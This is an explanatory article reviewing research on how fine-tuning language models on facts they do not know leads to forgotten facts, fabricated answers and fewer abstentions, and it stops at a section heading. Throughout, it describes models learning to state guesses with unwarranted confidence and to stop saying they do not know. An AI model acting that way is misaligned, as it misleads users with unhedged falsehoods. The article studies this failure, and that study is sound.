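# Does fine-tuning on unknown facts teach a language model to assert what it does not know?

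## Training a model on answers it does not know

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers train the network in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters over an enormous body of text to raise the probabilities it assigns to the tokens that actually come next. The model learns most of the facts it can later recall during this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text and so may well follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

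Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a target answer, and train the model further to reproduce those answers token by token. The dataset is far smaller than the pretraining corpus, sometimes only a few thousand examples.

Some of the target answers state facts that the base model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of such examples in a controlled experiment. They found that a model that had learned them gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it had been able to answer before. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in three other models. Researchers agree much less about why it happens.

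### The Benedict question

In their 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether their base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could answer questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" before any fine-tuning. The correct answer is Hubbard County, in Minnesota. They placed the question after ten different sets of four solved questions of the same pattern, such as "Where is Paris located?" For each set, they recorded the answer the model produced by always choosing the most likely next token, plus 16 answers sampled according to its probabilities, for a total of 170 answers. If none was correct, they classed the fact as unknown.

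Benedict failed the test. The likeliest-token answers included Louisiana and New Mexico, and the random draws included Washington and Texas. A model with a settled false belief about Benedict would presumably have kept naming the same state, whereas this model's top answer changed when the researchers changed the solved questions in front of it. It had apparently got as far as expecting an American state and not much further. (The scoring was strict. The researchers counted only exact matches, so "Minnesota" would presumably have failed too.)

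Suppose a developer now adds the question to the fine-tuning data with its correct answer. The training objective does not change from pretraining, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains with a familiar sentence: after "The quick brown fox" the model should give a high probability to "jumps", and after "The quick brown fox jumps" a high probability to "over". In SFT the text to predict is the target answer. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) defines the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as an average over the examples in the dataset. A question $q$ whose target answer has $n$ tokens, $a_1$ to $a_n$, contributes

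$$-\log p(a_1 \mid q) - \log p(a_2 \mid q, a_1) - \dots - \log p(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

Each $p$ is the probability that the model gives to one target token, given the question and the earlier target tokens. A target token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and its loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. As an invented example, if the model gives "France" a probability of 0.99 after the Paris question, that token's loss is about 0.01, and training has almost nothing to correct. If the model gives "Hubbard" a probability of 0.001 after the Benedict question, the token's loss is about 6.9. Raising the probability to 0.9 would reduce that loss to about 0.1.

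Equivalently, the loss compares the model's probabilities with a target distribution that puts 1 on the token the demonstrator wrote and 0 on every other token. The target is 0 for "Louisiana", a wrong state, and also for "I", the first token of "I don't know". These targets are the same whether or not the model could have recalled the fact.

A network can lower this loss by storing the fact about Benedict. Broader changes can also lower it a little, such as predicting a county where the network used to predict a state, or becoming less likely to start any answer with "I". The loss does not distinguish between these changes, which is a large part of why the effect has more than one possible explanation.

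### Copying someone who knows more

Researchers working on robots and other agents that act in sequence called this kind of training behaviour cloning before language models existed. Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, defines it as collecting demonstrations from human experts and training a system to make those demonstrations as likely as possible. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) applies the idea to text by treating the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the situation and the next token as the action, which makes ordinary next-token prediction behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, call imitation learning the dominant paradigm for understanding how language models train.

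*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training models, describes a known weakness of imitation. A model under SFT learns to copy the path the expert took, but not why the path was good. A person who answers a factual question with "Hubbard County" has remembered it or looked it up, but neither the memory nor the search appears in the target text, so the model sees only a question and a flat answer.

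Much work on imitation learning assumes that learner and expert have the same information, as *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) points out. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives an example of what can happen when they don't. An expert faces several doors, knows which one hides the best reward, and opens it at once. A student that copies the expert without this knowledge learns a policy that averages over what the expert knew, so it opens doors just as promptly without knowing which to open. Gao made the corresponding argument about language models. When the demonstrator knows more than the imitator, the imitator in effect guesses the missing information and then acts as confidently as if it had seen it. This is a theoretical prediction, and experiments are needed to show whether fine-tuned models behave this way.

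### How unknown facts get into the data

Even a careful developer can train a model on answers it does not know, because the people who write the target answers know things that the model does not and cannot see what it knows. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised the problem in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he said that it also arises when another model writes the data, and predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn both to follow instructions and to hallucinate more often. The stronger model, like a human writer, can supply facts that the smaller one does not know.

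Training answers can also contain facts a model does not know if they are written with retrieval, which means fetching documents and giving them to a model while it writes. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, fine-tuned a model on answers that a pretrained model had written unaided and, separately, on answers written with retrieved text. Training on the answers written with retrieved text made the model less factual, although one would expect such answers to be good training material. Gekhman and colleagues attributed this result to the new facts in the retrieved text. The trained model does not have the retrieved documents when it later answers on its own.

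In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) measured how common unknown facts are in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. They took 3,468 opening exchanges from the English part of OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers and other crowd contributors, and broke each response into single claims. For every claim that required knowledge, a second model wrote five questions that the claim would answer, and the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions received an answer that supported it and no more than two received one that contradicted it. By this test, the base model knew 79.4% of the claims.

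So about one claim in five was new to the model. The exact figure depends on the thresholds and on the model, since a larger model would probably know more. The figure also includes knowledge beyond encyclopedia facts, such as the three lines and syllable counts of a haiku when a user asks for one. Still, these were everyday requests to a chatbot, not selected for obscurity, and the share is considerable.

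Some developers have changed their practice in response. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, says that post-training should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, and cites Gekhman and colleagues for this principle.

In the cases that matter here, the target answers are true. Benedict, for example, is in Hubbard County. This effect therefore differs from a more familiar kind of error, in which a model repeats falsehoods from its training text. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, imitating people who had written it. Copying falsehoods from the fine-tuning data can't explain why a model that learns thousands of correct locations then misplaces a city it used to place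 correctly, because the data contained none. The model may have attached a correct answer to the wrong question, or made something up.

### Forgotten facts and fabricated answers

The literature uses the word "hallucination" for two different errors, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from this.

A forgotten fact is one the model got right before fine-tuning and gets wrong afterwards, as when its answer to the Paris question changes from "France" to "Belgium". Kaplan and colleagues use the word "hallucination" only for this error, not for errors due to gaps in pretraining. "Forgotten" describes only the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge may still be in the network, with the model's access to it impaired.

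A fabricated answer, such as "Louisiana" for Benedict, is a specific false answer to a question whose answer the model never knew. Becker and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, as any generated claim that contradicts real-world facts, so their measurements can include other factual errors as well as fabricated answers.

The base model fabricated its answer about Benedict before any fine-tuning, when prompts with four solved questions led it to produce a place name. So fine-tuning can't cause every fabricated answer, but it could make them more frequent by displacing "I don't know", or make the model state them more flatly. Many experiments can't detect either change, because they score short answers as right or wrong and the model nearly always gives an answer. It scores close to zero on unknown questions both before and after fine-tuning, so any fall in accuracy must come almost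 entirely from questions it partly knew before. The reason the model forgets facts may therefore reveal little about why it fabricates answers, and vice versa.

### Truthful, honest, or neither

A speaker is truthful to the extent that what it says is true. We can check this by comparing its statements with the facts, without considering the speaker's state of mind.

An honest speaker says only what it believes. Checking whether a language model is honest therefore requires finding out what it believes, which is itself a research problem.

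These definitions follow Evans and colleagues, who illustrate them with a system that looks at the sky and reports a bird or a plane. If it mistakes a plane for a bird and says "bird", it is honest but wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, also scores honesty and accuracy separately. It obtains the model's belief with a neutral prompt and its statement with a prompt that pressures it to deceive. It measures honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth.

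The Benedict case does not fit this scheme well. "Louisiana" is false, but it is hard to tell what the model believes about Benedict, or whether it believes anything. Under the rule in *Truthful AI*, a system that asserts something it does not believe is not honest, so an unqualified "Louisiana" fails if the model has no belief about the answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty more narrowly, as stating something the system "believes" to be false, which a model with no view about Benedict does not do. It also concedes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) requires a model to recognise what it does and does not know and to express its knowledge faithfully. The unqualified answer fails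 that standard even if it contradicts no belief. Philosophical definitions of lying usually also require an intention to deceive, which is even harder to establish here.

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a commonly used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to be making something up than to have learned a false belief. The scatter of states for Benedict is consistent with this, though one example is weak evidence.

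There are two competing accounts of what fine-tuning on unknown facts does. In the behavioural account, it teaches the model to answer without hedging, or without drawing on stored knowledge, regardless of what the model knows. In the interference account, which Kaplan and colleagues favour, storing new facts corrupts the recall of similar old ones.

Both explanations could be true, perhaps for different errors. The question is how much of the effect each explains, and whether the resulting false answers misreport what the model believes, reflect false beliefs, or do neither.

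## What happens when the share of unknown facts is varied

A fall in accuracy after fine-tuning could come from the length of the training, the format of the questions or the facts themselves. To isolate the effect of the facts, Gekhman and colleagues kept the size and subject matter of the fine-tuning data fixed and changed only the share of examples with facts the base model did not know. Most later work on the question builds on their experiment.

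### Four grades of knowledge

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each Wikidata entry links a subject to an object by a relation, for instance a person to a birthplace, and each relation has one question template, such as "Where was [E] born?" The researchers picked 12 relations at random for training and testing. They discarded 5 others that overlapped with these and reserved 7 for testing alone. For example, they discarded "Where did [E] die?" because it may draw on the same knowledge as the birthplace question. No subject or object appeared in both the training and test questions, so the model had to answer test questions from what it learned in pretraining.

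They graded each question with the test that the Benedict question failed, and called this scheme SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. For the greedy answers in the table, the model outputs the most likely token at every step, producing one answer for each of the ten prompts.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
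| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

(The paper's counts for the training questions give slightly different shares, 25% MaybeKnown and 34% Unknown.) The shares vary widely between relations. PaLM 2-S never gave the correct answer for more than half of the birthplace questions, compared with fewer than 5% of the questions asking which country a place is in.

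### Changing the share

Each training set in the main experiment had 6,142 questions and the same mix of relations. The researchers varied the share of Unknown examples from none to all. They trained all the model's parameters for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and compared the model at two points. The first, called early stopping, was the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate development set, usually between the fifth and the tenth. The second, called convergence, was the end of the run, when the model answered every training question correctly.

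Accuracy on the test questions fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, at every training length. This drop alone doesn't show that unknown facts do harm, because the size of the fine-tuning set was fixed and each Unknown example replaced a known one that might have helped.

The researchers therefore deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained again on what was left. At early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference, so the unknown facts had neither helped nor hurt much by then. At convergence, the models trained without them performed much better, and the gap grew with the share deleted. Those models also declined very little between early stopping and convergence, which suggests that long training was harmful mainly when the data contained unknown facts.

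The difference between the two stopping points seems to arise because the model learned unknown facts slowly. At the early stopping point, it could reproduce most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Test accuracy then declined as the model fitted the rest. Gekhman and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting and suggest stopping early or filtering out the unknown examples. They add that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, because each task can have its own best stopping point.

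### Which answers the model loses

In a second set of runs, the researchers trained on one SliCK category at a time, again with 6,142 examples. They also trained on a set with the natural mix of categories. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Training examples | All questions, early stopping | All questions, convergence | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, convergence |
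|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

Training on Unknown examples alone lowered overall accuracy from 37.5% to 25.8%, a loss of 11.7 points. HighlyKnown questions made up 2,464 of the 10,481 in the test, and accuracy on them fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. That is about 980 fewer correct answers, which lowered overall accuracy by 9.4 points. Losses on MaybeKnown questions lowered it by another 4.2 points, and small gains on WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions raised it by 1.9. These contributions are calculated from the paper's counts of test questions.

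So most of the loss consists of forgotten facts, largely ones that the base model had produced under all ten prompts. This is surprising if one expects fine-tuning to erase only the facts the model knew least well.

The base model could sometimes produce the answers to WeaklyKnown questions, yet training on them to convergence still cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions to 73.5%. The harm seems to increase as the model's knowledge of the training facts gets weaker, with no sharp change at the point where SliCK classifies a fact as unknown.

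MaybeKnown examples helped most. Training on HighlyKnown examples preserved HighlyKnown answers well, but the resulting model answered only 60.1% of MaybeKnown test questions correctly at early stopping, compared with 69.9% for the model trained on MaybeKnown examples. The MaybeKnown model lost almost no accuracy on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model needs to be trained on some facts it recalls unreliably in order to use such facts later.

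### A straight line through the results

The researchers summarised the main experiment with a linear regression. For every training set and every epoch, they counted how many known and how many unknown examples the model had fitted, meaning that it now answered them correctly. They then estimated test accuracy, in percent, from the two counts as shares of the whole training set:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \times \text{fitted known share} - 8.3 \times \text{fitted unknown share}$$

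The linear fit accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). Fitting an unknown example lowers accuracy by roughly as much as fitting a known example raises it.

For a training set of half known and half unknown examples that the model has fitted completely, both shares are 0.5, and the line predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4. The paper reports an observed accuracy of 38.8. The line predicts the change during training more closely. If the model had fitted all the known examples and none of the unknown ones at early stopping, which is roughly right, fitting the unknown half should lower accuracy by 4.15 points. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0 to 38.8.

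It does worse at the extremes. For a set made up entirely of fitted Unknown examples it gives 28.6, and the observed figure was 25.8. It also treats all known examples alike. A fully fitted set of WeaklyKnown examples should therefore reach 44.2, almost nine points above the 35.4 that the researchers measured. (They did not use the runs on single known categories to estimate the line.)

The high $R^2$ also calls for some caution, because successive epochs of one training run are not independent observations. The comparison with the same data after the unknown facts are deleted is better evidence that those facts cause the loss.

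### The spread to other relations

Accuracy also fell on the 7 relations that the model had not seen in fine-tuning, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the founder of a company. The drop was up to 6 points as the share of Unknown examples rose, compared with up to 14 on the relations in the training data. The corresponding regression has a constant of 36.2, a gain of 3.2 for known examples and a loss of 3.0 for unknown ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.95.

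Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for the behavioural account, and in particular for ungrounded answering, in which the model does not draw on its stored knowledge. This reading is natural because there is no obvious reason why learning a new fact about a town in Minnesota would disturb a stored fact about a company, whereas a habit of answering without recalling anything would easily carry over from one topic to another.

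Still, the spread of the harm is not conclusive, because the same network handles all these questions, and changing parameters that many facts share could also harm answers to unrelated questions. The benefit of known examples also spread, by about as much as the harm. As with any forgotten fact, the model may still store the answers it no longer gives.

### Experiments on other models and facts

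Two other papers from 2024 had found similar evidence with simpler comparisons. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) found in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that models fine-tuned on well-known facts answered more accurately than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. They also proved, for a simplified model, that training on a fact stored only weakly in pretraining can reduce the model's attention to the subject in every question about the same relation. This evidence is indirect, because a model may already know an obscure fact.

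*Learning or Self-aligning?* (Ren, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared only training data the model wholly knew with data it wholly didn't know, using multiple-choice questions and short training runs. Training on correct answers that conflicted with the model's own knowledge worked less well than training on answers that agreed with it.

Gekhman and colleagues had tested a single model, a limitation that Kaplan and colleagues later addressed by repeating the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, went further and controlled what the model knew in the first place. They invented 3,000 people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They then continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, half for use in training questions and half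 for testing. The other 1,000 people stayed unknown. (Gekhman and colleagues had considered invented facts and rejected them. In real data the model has usually heard of the subject, and pairing a real subject with a false object may overwrite an old fact instead of adding a new one.)

The baseline model trained only on questions about known people. Dang and colleagues replaced the known people with unknown ones in the questions about one attribute at a time, and trained for three epochs. Accuracy on that attribute, always tested on known people, dropped by more than half on average. For birth years, it fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by only about 1.5 points on average, which the researchers attributed to the known examples of those attributes that remained in the training data. On a set of real questions from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell from 19.9%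 to an average of about 16.4%.

A repeat of the test with real facts from four EntityQuestions relations showed the same pattern. Performance fell by an average of 37% on the relation with unknown facts and by 7% on the broader set of real questions. It fell by an average of 3% on the other three training relations, with a standard deviation just as large, so it is doubtful that the effect spread to them.

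The study also varied the share of unknown people within a single attribute from 5% to 100%. When the researchers kept the known examples in the data, accuracy fell slowly at first, then steeply once most of the people were unknown. When they removed the known examples, accuracy fell severely even with only a few unknown ones. They conclude that having no known examples of an attribute does more harm than a high overall share of unknown facts.

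That conclusion is plausible, but removing the known examples also removes training in recalling that attribute, which the baseline had plenty of. Some of the loss may come from this difference. A fairer control would train on the other three attributes and leave the fourth out completely.

These results also suggest that unknown facts can do harm before the model has learned them. Dang and colleagues saw large losses after three epochs, but the model needed about 20 to learn most of the unknown facts in its training data. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on facts about new individuals and likewise found that recall of facts about the old ones dropped quickly, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts into the training data helped only partly.

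The difference may come from the other examples in the data. Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did no harm at early stopping when the set also contained known examples of the relations tested. They couldn't make the same comparison for their all-Unknown set, because deleting the unknown facts would have left no data, and its accuracy was already the lowest of the five at early stopping. A developer probably can't rely on early stopping if the fine-tuning data cover some topic only with facts that are new to the model.

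Dang and colleagues also examined how the damage spreads to other tasks. They trained the model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as working out whether someone's birth year is odd, and then tested reworded versions. Performance fell by about 26% on the original task, by 17% to 19% on tasks with similar wording, and by only 6% to 7% on tasks with different wording. Whether the new task had the same meaning mattered much less. Performance fell by similar amounts when nearly identical wording asked about an odd year or an even one, but it fell much less when the original question was thoroughly paraphrased.

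This makes a completely general habit of ungrounded answering less likely, since such a habit should persist when questions are paraphrased. The result is consistent with a habit triggered by a question's wording, or with damage to whatever part of the network handles questions worded that way.

### What counts as unknown

All of these experiments depend on a test of what the model knows. SliCK classifies a fact as Unknown if the right answer never appeared in 170 attempts, 160 of which were random draws. If those draws were independent, an answer with a 1% chance on each would still go unseen about one time in five. The sampling settings also favoured likely answers, which makes a weak association harder to detect.

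Scoring answers by exact match adds some error. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers it had rejected and found that 90 were plainly wrong, six were paraphrases of the correct answer, and four were either more or less specific than the correct answer.

Even after training to convergence, no model in the single-category runs answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. The researchers also tried showing the base model the correct answer and asking whether it was true. When they classified facts as unknown because the model gave "true" a low probability, the fine-tuned model later answered many more of the supposedly unknown questions. SliCK is therefore a good test of what a model can produce. It doesn't show whether the model would recognise an answer that it can't produce, or knows part of it, as it seemed to know that Benedict was in America.

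### Accuracy and refusals

The larger limitation is that accuracy in the main experiment can't show whether fine-tuning made the model less willing to abstain, because it answered every test question. The model declined to answer some questions only when the researchers replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know".

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama already trained as an assistant. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Before fine-tuning, the model refused to answer 3,189 of their 21,036 questions, about 15%. It refused 758 after training on one unknown fact and none after training on ten.

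A run with one unknown fact and ten well-known ones also ended with no refusals, so the unknown facts may not be the cause. Every training example, known or not, showed a question followed directly by an answer, and that format may have been enough to eliminate refusals. The paper reports no run on known facts alone, which would have shown whether it was.

Forgetting in these runs also followed no simple rule, and the share of unknown facts predicts little with training sets this small. Of the 2,732 facts that the model had always answered correctly, 409 became unknown after training on 10 new facts, 392 after 50 and 314 after 100. After training on 10 facts, the model had partly collapsed onto a few answers, and "Alençon", a town in France, appeared 9,393 times. Adding ten known facts for each new one lowered the share of new facts to about 9%, yet more facts slipped to a lower grade of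 knowledge in four of the six dataset sizes. The clearest improvement came with 3,000 new facts, but the model had learned only 48% of those facts.

Becker and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts in ordinary chatbot answers, where refusals were possible from the start. They prepared three versions of their training data, each with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. In one version, the base model knew all of the claims that required knowledge. In another it knew half, and in the third it knew none.

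They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people. The model trained on known claims declined 214 of the requests, the half-known version produced a model that declined 13, and the model trained on unknown claims declined 4. In the biographies that the models did write, evidence supported 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of the claims respectively. On a wider range of 500 subjects the figures were 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%. Nearly all the damage had occurred by the time half the claims were unknown, which is quite unlike the straight line in the short-answer experiment. (The versions also differed in length, from 16.5 claims per answer down to 12.6, because unknown claims were rarer.)

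The model's refusals changed even though every version of the training data contained the same number of them. A likely reason is that in the all-known version, the model saw answers where it had the knowledge and refusals where it mostly lacked it, so it could use its own knowledge to predict which response came next. Unknown claims in the answers would have made that prediction less reliable. However, the model trained on known claims also gave fewer supported claims in its biographies, 2,679 against 4,268 for the half-known version, so part of its better record comes from refusing to write about people it could have said something true about.

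## The view that fine-tuning teaches answering regardless of knowledge

The behavioural account predates the experiments that vary the share of unknown facts. Gao described its main idea in 2021, with GPT-2 and GPT-3 in mind. OpenAI (2022) listed the same problem among ChatGPT's limitations in the post that introduced it. The post explained that supervised training misleads the model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the target answer depends on what the human demonstrator knows. Schulman's talk and a note by the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, both from April 2023, gave fuller versions. These writers argued mainly from how imitation works.

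### Star Wars and Han Solo

According to The Decoder's report of his talk, Schulman described a pretrained network as containing a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts. Fine-tuning teaches the network a function that operates on this graph and outputs tokens. For example, the network already has the fact that Star Wars is sci-fi, so fine-tuning it on the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches it only the behaviour of outputting the correct answer.

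Schulman's other example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The target is "Solo", and the pretraining data did not include it. The network can't get the answer from its graph, but training rewards it for answering anyway, so it learns to answer questions when it does not know the answer. (The example is a little unlucky, since a model could guess this title from the question.)

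Goldberg (2023) repeats the argument in more detail. He restricts it to questions where the user expects a truthful answer from the model's own knowledge, excluding summaries of a supplied text and creative writing. If the model knows the answer, training links the question to the answer and, he hopes, strengthens the steps that led from one to the other. If the model doesn't know the answer, training links the two anyway. The model may simply memorise the pair, which Goldberg considers harmless but not very useful, because the developer wants it to handle questions outside the training data. Or it may generalise from the pair and learn to make things up, which Goldberg describes as teaching the model to lie.

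Schulman added that language models seem able to estimate whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions. The account depends on some such ability, because a model can't disregard what it knows about its own knowledge if it has no such information. He said that demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt but not when, and proposed using reinforcement learning to teach it when.

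### Two costs in one loss

Splitting the SFT loss into two parts makes the argument more exact. Divide all the responses a model could give into flat answers and everything else, which includes abstentions and hedged answers. Let $u$ be the probability that the model gives some flat answer to a question $q$. Let $c$ be the probability that a flat answer, if the model gives one, is the target $a$. The model then produces the target with probability $u \times c$, and the loss is

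$$-\log p(a \mid q) = -\log u - \log c$$

The term $-\log u$ is the cost of answering at all, and $-\log c$ is the cost of the particular answer.

Suppose a base model gives a flat answer to half of all questions, whatever they are about. The loss from answering at all is then 0.69 for both Paris and Benedict. If $c$ takes the probabilities from the earlier example, the loss from the particular answer is about 0.01 for Paris and 6.9 for Benedict.

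Training makes the model less likely to abstain. If the model computes $u$, the probability that it gives a flat answer, from an internal score with the usual logistic function, each training example raises that score in proportion to $1 - u$, whether or not the model knows the answer. With enough examples, $u$ approaches 1 for every knowledge state in the training data, and probably for others that the model does not distinguish from them.

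The result changes if demonstrators sometimes abstain. Suppose they do so on a share $s$ of some type of question. The average cost of choosing between a flat answer and an abstention is then

$$-(1-s)\log u - s\log(1-u)$$

This is lowest at $u = 1 - s$, so the model learns to abstain as often as the demonstrators did. If they never abstained, it learns never to abstain. The model would learn to abstain mainly on questions it can't answer only if the demonstrators abstained more often on those questions (a higher $s$), and they can't reliably do this without seeing what the model knows.

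The loss on the specific answer is harder to reduce when the fact is unknown. Learning to predict counties in general reduces it a little, but beyond that the model has to memorise the answer, because it can't infer Hubbard County from the name Benedict.

A model can assert many more falsehoods just because it abstains less often. Suppose a model gives 40% credence to the right answer on each of many questions, is right 40% of the time when it answers, and abstains on a random half of the questions. It then asserts a falsehood on 30% of the questions and a truth on 20%. If developers train it never to abstain, without changing its beliefs, it asserts a falsehood on 60% and a truth on 40%.

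In practice, a model's abstentions probably track its knowledge to some degree, which makes the trade worse. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 95% credence in each answer. It has only 10% credence in its answers to another 50, and declines 40 of those. On average, it gives 48.5 correct answers and 11.5 wrong ones. If it answers all 100 questions instead, it gives 52.5 correct answers and 47.5 wrong ones.

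In both examples the number of correct answers goes up, so a test that counts only correct answers would record the loss of abstention as an improvement.

### Calibrated about the demonstrator

The title of Gao's post states that behaviour cloning is miscalibrated. This seems wrong at first because the logarithmic loss rewards calibration, which means that events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time. Averaged over the data, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the demonstrator writes each token.

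However, those probabilities are forecasts of what a better-informed person will write. Let $h$ stand for information that the demonstrator has and the model lacks, such as the location of Benedict. The model's probability for a text $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling a text from this sum is equivalent to the guessing that Gao describes, in which the model draws a value of $h$ according to its prior probabilities and then writes as if it had observed that value.

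Suppose the model assigns a 40% probability to Minnesota and divides the rest among other states. The demonstrator always knows the state and names it without hedging, so every answer the model might sample is also unhedged. The 40% may be a good forecast of what the demonstrator will write, but it does not appear in the text. A reader sees only "Minnesota" or "Louisiana", stated as if the writer had looked it up. To express its uncertainty, the model would have to write something the demonstrator never wrote.

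*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of a related error. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator who doesn't know gives each box a probability of one half, which is correct as a prediction of the expert's choice. If the imitator then sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly conclude that the prize is there.

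But if the imitator chooses box 1 itself, by sampling from its prediction, and then treats that choice as the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They solve it by treating the imitator's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about where the prize was beforehand.

The box example goes further than Gao's argument that the text overstates what the model knows, because the model's later predictions are also wrong. A chatbot writing a long reply could make this later error by treating its own "Louisiana" as evidence for the next sentence. Tests with answers of a few words give the model little opportunity to do this, so Gao's point is the relevant one for most of the experiments.

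Gao also argues that the mismatch can occur without hidden information. An agent that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will copy how often the demonstrator used a calculator, and so use one too rarely. A more capable agent will use the calculator when it doesn't need to. Goldberg sees the same danger in training on another model's answers, because the student may learn to decline questions that it could answer but its teacher could not. The behavioural account therefore predicts too much doubt when the model knows more than its teacher, and too little when it knows less.

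### Imitations of ChatGPT

Smaller models trained to imitate ChatGPT gave researchers an early chance to look for these effects. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT's output. Their broad dataset contained about 50,000 conversations that users had shared, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on public servers. They also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The table shows the LLaMA models' scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

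| Model | Before fine-tuning | After broad imitation | After imitation on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation made the models less accurate but more assured. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's outputs to be authoritative in tone before fine-tuning, and 99% after training on 20 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. With 80 million and 150 million tokens the figure was 98%, the same as for ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's outputs as at least equal to ChatGPT's. In one example, the model answered a technical question about machine learning with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

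This fits the behavioural account well. The models learned to sound informed from relatively little data but did not learn the information itself. Gudibande and colleagues, citing Schulman, Gao and Goldberg, warn that training on a better model's answers may teach a model to guess.

Still, the study provides little evidence about unknown facts in particular, because the researchers did not test which of ChatGPT's facts LLaMA already knew. They attribute the lower scores to the mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Accuracy rose after training on the 6,000 short answers, even though ChatGPT wrote those too and some were presumably new to LLaMA. Practice with the test format may have outweighed any harm from the new facts. The models trained for only one epoch, which is little time to memorise new facts. Some of LLaMA's less authoritative outputs may also have failed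 to follow the instruction, a common fault in base models.

The imitation models also learned to refuse harmful requests as ChatGPT does. A model can copy that kind of abstention because the request itself shows when to refuse, but a question about Benedict looks much the same whether or not the model knows where Benedict is.

### Unhedged and ungrounded answering

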